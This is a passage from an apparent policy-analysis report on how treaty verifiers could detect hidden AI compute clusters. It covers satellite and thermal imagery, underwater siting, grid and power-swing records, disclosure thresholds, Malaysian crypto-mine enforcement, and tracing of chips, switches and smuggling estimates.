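xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, allowed a comparison between two methods. The local utility had published a satellite image on which it marked one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. FAS noticed a third substation about as big as the planned one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. That was close to the utility's own plans, under which the first two would supply 150 megawatts between them and the third another 150. The estimates from cooling equipment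 ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts. The substations gave a better answer here, but only because the utility had already said how much power one of them could supply.

Memphis is also the closest public example of overhead images showing that an operator had exceeded a permitted limit. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The searchers knew the address and the limit, and the turbines were outdoors and easy to count. An inspector checking a declared site might have all these advantages, but someone searching for an undeclared site would have none of them.

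### What researchers have and haven't found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the project covered 13 large US sites in late 2025. They held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of all the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia as of August 2026. By December 3, 2026, estimated coverage had reached the 46% mentioned earlier.

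Most of the other 54% is probably in ordinary data centers that the researchers have not added yet, so the gap does not show that someone is hiding compute. The researchers generally leave out data centers that began operating before 2024, and they add the largest sites first. They accept smaller sites outside the United States, but most of the sites are still American. Many local governments don't put permits online, and some data centers are so obscure that nobody has written about them. *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, 404 Media's report on the project, describes its aim as giving the public information that industry insiders already have.

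Higher coverage would not prove that nothing is hidden, either. One percent of the compute delivered by late 2025 was about 150,000 H100e, more than any of the proposed treaties would allow in one cluster. The estimate of total compute would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to distinguish a gap of that size from estimation error. A treaty verifier would therefore need to account for particular chips and buildings rather than rely on a global percentage.

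### What disappears as sites shrink

All the examples so far are very large. Koopmanschap and Barten traced how the cooling equipment changes at smaller sizes, and used a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings to see how common each type of equipment is.

| Heat to remove | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings over 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
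| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Small air conditioners with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

Koopmanschap and Barten equate these sizes with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. By the power figures in the previous section, 10 megawatts would run only 5,000 to 7,000 H100s.

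The main sign of a 10-megawatt cluster is cooling equipment that is unusual for the building's size. The computers fit in about 2,000 square meters, while cooling towers are mostly found on buildings many times larger. The 3% of smaller buildings that have cooling towers still amount to a lot of buildings in a big country, but most of their towers are presumably small rooftop units rather than tall rows on the ground.

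The quantity of cooling equipment is a more reliable clue than its type. The table lists air-cooled chillers for 1-megawatt sites, but the Abilene site also uses them, and each of its buildings draws well over 100 megawatts. One such chiller typically removes about a megawatt of heat, so a 10-megawatt site would need ten or more, which would look odd around a building the size of a supermarket. A 1-megawatt site needs only one or two, like a hotel or a hospital, and a 0.1-megawatt site has the same air conditioners as a shop.

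The number of buildings to check grows accordingly. Consider again a country with 100,000 buildings, and suppose they are equipped like American ones. A searcher who flagged every building with a central chiller would have about 3,000 to check, and one who flagged every building with packaged air conditioning would have 43,000. Aerial photographs don't solve this problem because they still show only the outside of a building, even though drones and airplanes can photograph it from the side and capture details of a few centimeters. They also require access to the country's airspace.

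The only published test of detection by size seems to be by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a classifier to distinguish data centers from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

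This fits the pattern in the cooling equipment, but four sites is a very small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range, which corresponds to roughly 2,000 to 7,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's account gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many buildings the program would wrongly flag in a real search.

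They acknowledge that their detection threshold of about 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret government methods might find smaller sites. The test does show that one person with a program can find large ones. For smaller sites, Baker and colleagues are probably right that images are most useful when combined with inspections, because someone has to visit the suspicious buildings to learn which ones matter.

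### Looking for heat

Ordinary photographs are much better at showing that a building exists than that it is running. Thermal cameras may help show whether it is running because they record infrared radiation from warm surfaces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips inside run constantly. That would take several images at different hours, because the sun can also warm a roof.

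Until recently, satellites could not do this for single buildings. The public Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill a fifth of one pixel. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The same building would fill about 160 of its pixels. According to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), the company began selling the service in June.

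The best public example of such images shows a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) reports that heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The company misleadingly called the image "near-real-time". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the image came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite stopped operating in December 2023, so the image was about two years old when SatVu released it. It is still fair evidence of what a thermal camera can detect at a very large site.

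SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the newer satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude. A searcher would want similar early notice of a new data center, but a refinery is much hotter than a data center.

SatVu, which sells thermal images, appears not to have published a hit rate or a false alarm rate for data centers, and a few striking examples don't establish either. Clouds block thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. The Rockdale image also illustrates a problem that better resolution won't fix, because a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster with the same power draw give off the same amount of heat. A 100-kilowatt cluster gives off no more heat than a supermarket. Thermal images are therefore most useful for checking whether a site the searcher has already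 found is running, and roughly how much of it. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones this way.

### Data centers under water

People sometimes suggest hiding a data center from satellites entirely by putting it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what a searcher could detect if a state tried this with 100,000 H100e. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and need 75 to 100 sealed pods. Nobody has built an underwater data center close to that size. Microsoft's best-known trial, off Orkney in Scotland, used 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged Chinese facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

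Once the pods were running, they would be very hard to find. Ordinary cameras can't see down to the 30 to 35 meters at which current pods sit, and radar does not penetrate seawater. The heat would help only in calm water. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the heat released by the amount of water that carries it away:

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

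A 150-megawatt cluster in a still lake would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the cluster were 300 meters wide and the water moved past it at 5 millimeters per second and mixed to a depth of 35 meters. The warming could reach 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Most open coastal water moves much faster, so the warming there would be hard to distinguish from natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5°C. HotSat-2 does not help much because its camera lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately, and the satellites that have them produce much coarser images.

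Sound offers a slightly better chance. The pods' transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local electricity supply, and an underwater microphone might detect this from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the searcher would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center. The host country could detect the drone.

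Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. It would take shipyards that can make pressure-resistant hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped broadcasting, even at night or through cloud.

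The ships would return to make repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Common repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, need someone on site. Servers in Microsoft's sealed pod failed an eighth as often as comparable ones on land, but Teague and colleagues do not expect optical connections to benefit similarly. A state could instead install a lot of spare equipment, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

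They conclude that a state would more likely choose a site underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Construction could reveal either kind of site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes looking for underground data centers with the methods governments already have for detecting digging, and a new industrial building goes through the same visible stages of construction as any other. An existing building would skip most of those stages, leaving only the new cooling and electrical equipment to notice.

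A searcher who starts late may miss the construction phase. If a ship laid the cable before monitoring began, or during what looked like normal commercial work, the searcher would see nothing distinctive at sea afterward. On land, the searcher can check archived satellite images, which FAS finds easier to obtain than new ones.

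## Reading the electricity supply

A cluster inside an existing building may be hard to detect from above, but it still needs electricity, usually from a utility. At 17 to 20 megawatts, a site with 10,000 H100s would be among the largest customers of many local utilities. The utility knows how much power each customer uses but often not what for, so its records are more useful for listing possible sites than for confirming that one contains a cluster.

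### What a utility can see

Anyone who wants several megawatts of power has to apply to the utility. The application gives a location, a date and a maximum load, and the utility works out whether its lines can carry the load and if it needs new transformers or a substation. NERC, the organization that writes reliability rules for the North American grid, described such customers in a 2025 white paper, *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*. Eubanks (2025) included the paper in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.*, submitted to Missouri's utility regulator. One of the white paper's examples is Dominion Energy, whose territory in Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Customers who want to connect to Dominion's high-voltage lines must fill in a form with a special section for data centers.

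Applications to connect to the grid are an early but unreliable lead. Companies often apply in several regions to see which offers the best deal, and some projects never go ahead. In April 2025, large customers waiting to connect to the grid run by the Texas operator, ERCOT, had requested 136 gigawatts, while the system's record peak was about 85 gigawatts.

Once a site is running, its meter typically records consumption every 15 minutes to an hour. Koopmanschap and Barten say to look for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most shops and offices, unlike data centers, use much less power at 3 a.m. than at noon. A mismatch between the load and the customer's stated business is probably a better clue than the pattern alone, since a furniture warehouse, for example, doesn't need 2 megawatts all night.

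These records are scattered among grid operators and local utilities. New England's grid operator, for example, sees applications for wholesale service but not those from retail customers, who apply to their local utility. A national search would therefore require data from many companies, and a foreign searcher would need their cooperation or another way to get the data. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid directly.

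### The power swings of a training run

Training a large model can cause swings in a site's load that ordinary meters miss. Each chip works on a share of the calculation, then waits while the chips exchange results. The chips also pause to save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that because all the chips do this together, thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power demand at the same moment. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) write in *EasyRider* that a GPU can go from peak power to idle within milliseconds.

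NERC's white paper gives three examples of how large the changes can be:

- A 50-megawatt block of an AI training site was recorded as it started a run. At its fastest, its load changed by almost half of its rated power in a quarter of a second.
- The load of xAI's Colossus in Memphis can change by 35 to 70 megawatts or more within a minute as training starts and stops.
- A North American data center dropped from about 450 megawatts to 40 in 36 seconds. It later stayed at around 7 megawatts for four hours, then climbed back to 450 in a few minutes.

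The white paper does not say what the third site was doing, so only the first two are clearly examples of training.

A regular, repeating swing in power draw is good evidence of a big training run, if the recording is fast enough to show it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that traditional industrial loads don't change in this internally synchronized way over milliseconds. Inference doesn't produce the swing either, at least with the methods in use when NERC wrote its white paper, because the chips answer different users' requests at different times.

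But few sites have a fast enough recorder. A swing that repeats every second disappears in a 15-minute average. NERC complains that investigators could analyze some grid disturbances only because someone happened to have a high-speed recorder nearby. This is slowly changing. Evergy, a utility in Missouri and Kansas, now requires high-speed recorders at its large customers' sites.

Other equipment can produce similar swings. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that grid monitoring has linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. In 2023, a data center in the Midwest produced an oscillation at that frequency, but its power electronics caused it, not its computing work. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, also produce large, irregular swings. At a cryptocurrency mine with a control fault, the load oscillated by about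 25 megawatts before the operator cut it by 298 megawatts in 25 seconds.

The biggest problem for a searcher is that honest operators are trying to eliminate the power swings, which can damage generators and transformers. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about computing loads, partly because of oscillations too fast for grid staff to react to. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that makes the GPUs draw extra power during the pauses, and reports that it completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster. Jensen and colleagues get a similar result with filters and batteries in the rack, though they have tested only a 10-kilowatt prototype. A flat load therefore does not show that a site isn't training a model, and it will become even weaker evidence as more operators adopt these methods.

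*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that inspectors could identify a chip's work from its power use when the opponent is a capable state. It suggests the method could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so they could record the power use of each kind of job. This would help at a declared site, but inspectors can't get that access at a site they haven't found.

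Cluster size also affects how far away a recorder could detect power swings. In 2019, a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation that caused swings of up to 50 megawatts in New England, because it matched a natural frequency of the eastern grid. A gigawatt training site might conceivably be noticeable from that far away. The IT load of a cluster of 10,000 H100s can swing by at most about 15 megawatts, so the recorder would have to be at or near the site.

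Grid faults can also reveal data centers. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, many data centers switched to backup power at once. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, puts the drop in demand at roughly 3,000 megawatts. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives 3,800 and reports that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. A utility could check which customers' demand dropped within seconds of a fault. This check would also flag cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas facilities, whose demand has dropped in the same way in Texas. It might miss AI training sites, because many have no backup supply for their chips and restart from a checkpoint instead.

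### How many customers look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many other customers have a steady load like a cluster's. Their data center counts come from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study of the industry by Pilz and Heim. The chip counts below are based on the power figures from earlier sections.

| Steady load | H100s it could run | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with a similar load |
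|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 5,000 | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | about 500 | Somewhere between the other two counts | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | about 50 | 10,000–30,000 | Supermarkets and other businesses with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night |

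The first count is certainly too low today. Pilz and Heim were only 70% confident in it and thought it was probably an undercount even in 2023, because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. Data centers have also multiplied since then. Their share of US electricity use was 4.4% in 2023 and could reach as much as 12% by 2028, according to forecasts cited by NERC.

Cryptocurrency mines also resemble clusters at the top of the range. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Their average capacity is 75 megawatts, enough for around 40,000 H100s.

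At the bottom of the range, Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers among which a 100-kilowatt load would fit. This seems too high if it means customers who draw 100 kilowatts around the clock. American businesses use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 160 gigawatts, which could supply 1.6 million such customers only if no other business used any electricity. The true number is more likely in the hundreds of thousands, which is still far too many to visit.

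A government could check every steady 10-megawatt customer in a mid-sized country by hand, because there might be only a few hundred and most would be well-known factories. At 1 megawatt, it would need another clue to narrow the list, such as more cooling equipment than the building should need. At 100 kilowatts, the load alone is nearly useless for finding a cluster.

### Sizes at which owners must disclose

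Some owners have to declare a data center whether or not anyone suspects them. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, which has the lowest threshold of the major rules, requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. American rules start at much larger sizes because they are meant to keep the grid stable.

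| Rule | Size at which it applies | Size in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power | About 350 | In force |
| New York grid operator's connection study | 10 MW on lines of 115 kV or more, otherwise 80 MW | 5,000–5,700, otherwise 39,000–46,000 | In use in July 2025 |
| Texas grid operator's large-load process | 75 MW, or 20 MW beside a power plant | 37,000–43,000, or 10,000–11,500 | In use in July 2025 |
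| Midwest grid operator's reliability rules | Above 50 MW, with extra rules if at least 25 MW is IT power | 25,000–29,000 | Proposed in September 2026 |
| NERC's standards for computing loads | 50 MW on lines of 100 kV or more | 25,000–29,000 | Proposed in October 2026 |

The New York and Texas figures come from NERC's white paper. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) describes the Midwest proposal, and *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the size limit in NERC's proposed standards.

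NERC's rules would be the most useful to a searcher because they would cover the whole country. Until now, data center owners have not had to register with NERC. In July 2026, the federal energy regulator, FERC, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which gives NERC until the end of the year to file standards and propose who must register. NERC submitted a proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

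An earlier draft of the registration rules would have covered smaller sites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes a threshold of 20 megawatts on lines of at least 60 kilovolts, for any site with 1 megawatt or more of computing. A factory with a modest server hall would have had to register. With a limit of 50 megawatts, a site with 20,000 H100s could avoid registration. The US Energy Department had also suggested 20 megawatts as the starting point for its principles on connecting large customers, according to the law firm White & Case.

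A fixed threshold also gives owners a reason to build just below it, as NERC warns in its white paper. Registration reveals little about what the computers do, because NERC's working definition of a computational load covers any demand from servers, storage and networking hardware. A bank's data center and an AI cluster would go on the same list.

Someone hiding a cluster would presumably not register it. The rules would still help the searcher, because most innocent sites would be on the register and a 60-megawatt load missing from it would stand out. How well this works depends on the utilities, and NERC (2026) found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads.

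State regulators could ask utilities for more information. Eubanks, who manages engineering analysis for the staff of Missouri's utility commission, recommended that a utility file a set of documents before serving a new large customer, including the expected demand over the whole contract, a digital map of the boundary of the utility's facilities, evidence of zoning approval, and records of talks with the water, sewer and gas suppliers. A searcher with all of these could check them against each other.

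### Generating power on site

An operator can avoid most of these records by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is fairly easy for a cluster of any size, and expect it to look less suspicious as governments encourage data centers to bring their own power.

Grid operators already have less information about such sites. NERC warns in a white paper that a load supplied directly by a neighboring generator may not go through the same studies as one supplied by the grid. Mondaq's *FERC directs revisions to enable co-located load data centers and generation* gives an example from new federal instructions to PJM. If a 1,000-megawatt power plant uses 900 megawatts for a data center beside it and relies on the grid for only 100, PJM has to study only the 100. Texas, by contrast, sets a lower threshold for sites beside power plants than for others.

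An operator that generates its own electricity is harder to detect through the grid, but it loses some of that secrecy because it has to bring in fuel. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 20-megawatt site would need about 120,000 liters a day, or four road tankers. Gas generators supplied by pipeline would need no tankers, but the gas company would then have a meter record in place of the electricity company's.

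Generating power on site also increases the heat released. An engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity has to burn 50 megawatts' worth of fuel to produce 20. The other 30 megawatts leaves as heat through the exhaust and the engine's cooling system, on top of the 20 that the computers and their cooling give off. The site would therefore release two and a half times as much heat as one on the grid. It would also have a row of generators or turbines outdoors, like those in the aerial photographs of Memphis.

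A smaller cluster leaves smaller signs in the electricity supply. A site with 100 H100s needs about 200 kilowatts, which one truck-sized diesel generator can supply with a tanker delivery every three or four weeks. Many farms and building sites use that much diesel.

### Whether a state could hide the supply

A government has options a smuggler lacks, because it may own the utility, the power plants and the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes a violator could be a well-resourced state and expects covert data centers to be hard to detect. It recommends tracking the chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

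In a large country, even a large cluster would add little to national electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 170 to 200 megawatts, which is less than 0.02% of China's average consumption of more than 1,100 gigawatts (about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year). Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have checked China's economic statistics by comparing electricity use with reported growth, but a difference this small would be lost in ordinary errors. They also note that a state might evade energy monitoring by putting the data center inside a power plant.

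A state that hides its cluster's electricity use must still hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that power records and images fail for independent reasons, so a site that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electrical load, and a site with an ordinary load may look unusual from above. A state that put its cluster in a power plant would have to add server halls and cooling to a type of site that foreign intelligence agencies probably already watch. The plant would also send less power to the grid than its fuel use implied, and its staff would know the reason.

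This reply is stronger in a small country. Where average consumption is 2 gigawatts, a 200-megawatt cluster would use a tenth of it, and the government would have to find that power somewhere. In a country the size of China or the United States, electricity data is unlikely to reveal even a very large site to a searcher without access to the utilities. The same data could be very effective for a government searching for a cluster that a private company has hidden.

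### Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines

Nobody has published a record of using electricity data to search for hidden AI clusters. The closest precedent is the search for illegal cryptocurrency mines, which have the same steady load.

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in large pools, groups that combine their computing power and split the rewards. It put China's share at zero in July and August 2021 and at 22% in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, so many miners had probably kept running while disguising their location. Bitcoin mining used very roughly 10 gigawatts worldwide at the time, so China's share would have been about 2 gigawatts, enough for a million H100s.

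This result is discouraging for a searcher because the Chinese government could demand any record it wanted from its utilities. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Internet addresses can make the estimate too high or too low, and some local officials may have known about the mines and left them alone. The estimate also doesn't show how big the individual sites were.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that had used electricity illegally to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025, according to *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft*. The utility lost 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. DW reports that police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials carried out raids together.

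The searchers combined several methods:

- **Meters on transformers.** In a pilot project, the utility measured the power flowing through local substations to find "energy gaps", as The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) describes. If a transformer supplies much more than its customers' meters record, someone is bypassing a meter.
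- **Smart meters**, which report tampering quickly.
- **A list of suspects.** The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* reports that the utility keeps a database of owners and tenants with suspected links to theft, and uses it to choose which buildings to inspect.
- **Drones and handheld sensors.** Drones look for unusual heat and officers on the ground check for abnormal power use, according to Ngo (2025), in *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*.
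- **Complaints from neighbors**, some of whom had heard recorded birdsong that miners were playing to cover the noise of their machines.

The sites were small, with an average loss of about 330,000 ringgit ($80,000) each. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 800,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to draw about 90 kilowatts for a year or 45 for two. Ninety kilowatts would run about 50 H100s. So a utility with enough access can find sites a hundred times smaller than those that satellite images reliably show.

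The loss figures may be less exact than they look. Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reports 30 cases and 10.46 million ringgit of losses in the state of Melaka in 2024, and 85 cases and 29.63 million ringgit in 2025. Losses average almost exactly 349,000 ringgit per case in both years, which suggests that officials multiplied the number of cases by a standard amount. The average site could be several times larger or smaller than that amount implies.

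No one knows how many mines the searchers missed, either. State officials took the rise in Melaka as a sign that mining was increasing, but better searching would also produce a rise. Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026) quotes a deputy minister's estimate that theft still costs the country 700 million ringgit a year, only slightly below the average of about 800 million for 2020 to 2025. Weak penalties may be part of the reason theft persists. New Straits Times' *Illegal Bitcoin miners steal RM700m in power annually* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for a first offense is 50,000 ringgit, less than a sixth of the average loss per mine, although a court can also imprison the offender for a year.

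The most important difference between these miners and the operator of a hidden AI cluster is that the miners were stealing electricity. The transformer meters detect electricity that nobody has paid for, and an AI operator could pay the bill. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, while an AI operator spends far more on chips and has little reason to risk them to save on power. Malaysia's results are therefore much better evidence about finding thieves than about finding a 90-kilowatt customer with a working meter and a plausible business.

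Mines are also easier to spread across small sites. Each machine works almost independently, so a miner can put a few in an empty house with an ordinary internet connection and switch them off when power is expensive. Training a large model requires fast links between the chips, which favors bigger sites, though distributed training weakens this constraint. Mining machines are also much cheaper than AI servers. The Block reports that Malaysian authorities destroyed more than 900 mining machines in 2024, worth about $480,000 in total, or roughly $500 each, while a single eight-chip H100 server costs about $300,000.

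## Following purchases, shipments and people

AI servers are expensive and few companies make them, so most servers leave a trail of orders, invoices and shipping records before anyone switches them on. Even fewer companies make the chips inside. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and that only three companies make that memory. A searcher who can see these companies' sales can follow the chips from the manufacturer onward instead of looking for buildings.

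### What the builder of a large cluster has to order

A building for 10,000 H100s needs large transformers. In recent years these have often taken two years or more to arrive, so the builder may order them well before the chips. The building also needs 17 to 20 large air-cooled chillers, plus spares. Any big data center or factory might place similar orders. A site with 100 H100s can use a transformer of the size a supermarket uses and air conditioners a local contractor has in stock.

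Network equipment is better evidence of an AI cluster. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, so each H100 usually has its own network port running at 400 gigabits per second, about 400 times as fast as a good home connection. The eight chips in one server exchange data over built-in links, so a cluster needs switches for this only when it has two or more servers.

The number of switches a cluster needs depends on how many ports each switch has. A common type has 64, so one switch can connect up to 64 chips. To connect more, builders arrange switches in layers. Each switch in the bottom layer uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for links to the layer above. Two layers can connect 2,048 chips, and a larger cluster needs a third.

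| H100s | Layers of switches | Switches | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 48 | about 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | about 780 | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. A real cluster may have fewer switches, because builders often save money by using fewer in the network's upper layers. Copper cables work at these speeds for only a few meters, so most of the longer links are optical fibers with a transceiver at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs tens of thousands of transceiver connections.

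A searcher can compare these orders. A customer who buys 10,000 accelerators and no switches is probably not building a cluster and may be reselling the chips. One who buys 800 fast switches but no accelerators has probably obtained them elsewhere. Nvidia sells both, so it could notice some of these mismatches in its own records.

The comparison is weaker for small clusters. Cloud companies and universities also buy fast switches, so an order for 48 would not stand out. Newer hardware needs fewer separate switches, because an NVL72 rack links its 72 GPUs internally.

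### Counting the world's chips

Another approach is to estimate how many chips manufacturers have produced, subtract those with known owners, and see how many are left. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures from around the end of 2025:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Attributed to other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 |

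They expect that researchers could trace much of the last two groups, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is their judgment of what more tracing could achieve, not a calculation.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e. It also estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Those H20s alone outnumber the 1.12 million "chips" attributed to China, but they amount to only about 224,000 H100e. The missing million could therefore be a million H100s or about 400,000 of the faster B200s.

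The count is also too uncertain to reliably show a gap of a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The uncertainty about one company's chips is therefore larger than the unexplained remainder. Epoch AI can partly check how many chips exist, but not who has them. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes converting chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory the chips would have used, and comparing the results with industry estimates of supply.

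Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If the total was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and kept growing at that rate, it would be about 50 million at the end of 2026. If the unexplained share also stayed the same, Koopmanschap and Barten's one million would now be about 2.6 million. For comparison, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

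A chip whose owner is unknown to Epoch AI isn't necessarily hidden. In its answers to common questions, Epoch AI explains that the "Other" category includes many ordinary buyers:

- **Smaller cloud companies** are probably the largest group. CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, enough for at least 400,000 H100s, and there are dozens of others.
- **"Sovereign AI" projects**, which governments outside the United States support, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of them, so they overlap with the other groups.
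- **Businesses and research laboratories** buy chips for their own use.

Some owners in this category are known. Epoch AI includes Tesla to keep its charts simple, although it has a confident estimate of Tesla's chips. Other chips may be in transit or awaiting installation, because Epoch AI counts a chip once its maker records the sale, and installation can take weeks or months after delivery.

Chips with a known owner may still have been diverted. Epoch AI's ownership data shows which company controls the chips, but not which building they are in or what they are used for. It also relies heavily on sales records, where a front company can appear as an ordinary customer. The unexplained remainder is therefore a poor upper limit on hidden compute, and is mainly useful for identifying sales that need a closer look.

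Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). National totals can help in deciding which countries to search, but they can't identify a site.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI normally leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, so most of them are presumably in the "Other" category. Three groups have published estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published the first in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI built a more detailed model in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

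| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1,600,000 H100e |

If all the smuggled chips came from the 3.36 million H100e held by other owners, they would make up a fifth of that category by Epoch AI's median estimate and nearly half by its upper estimate.

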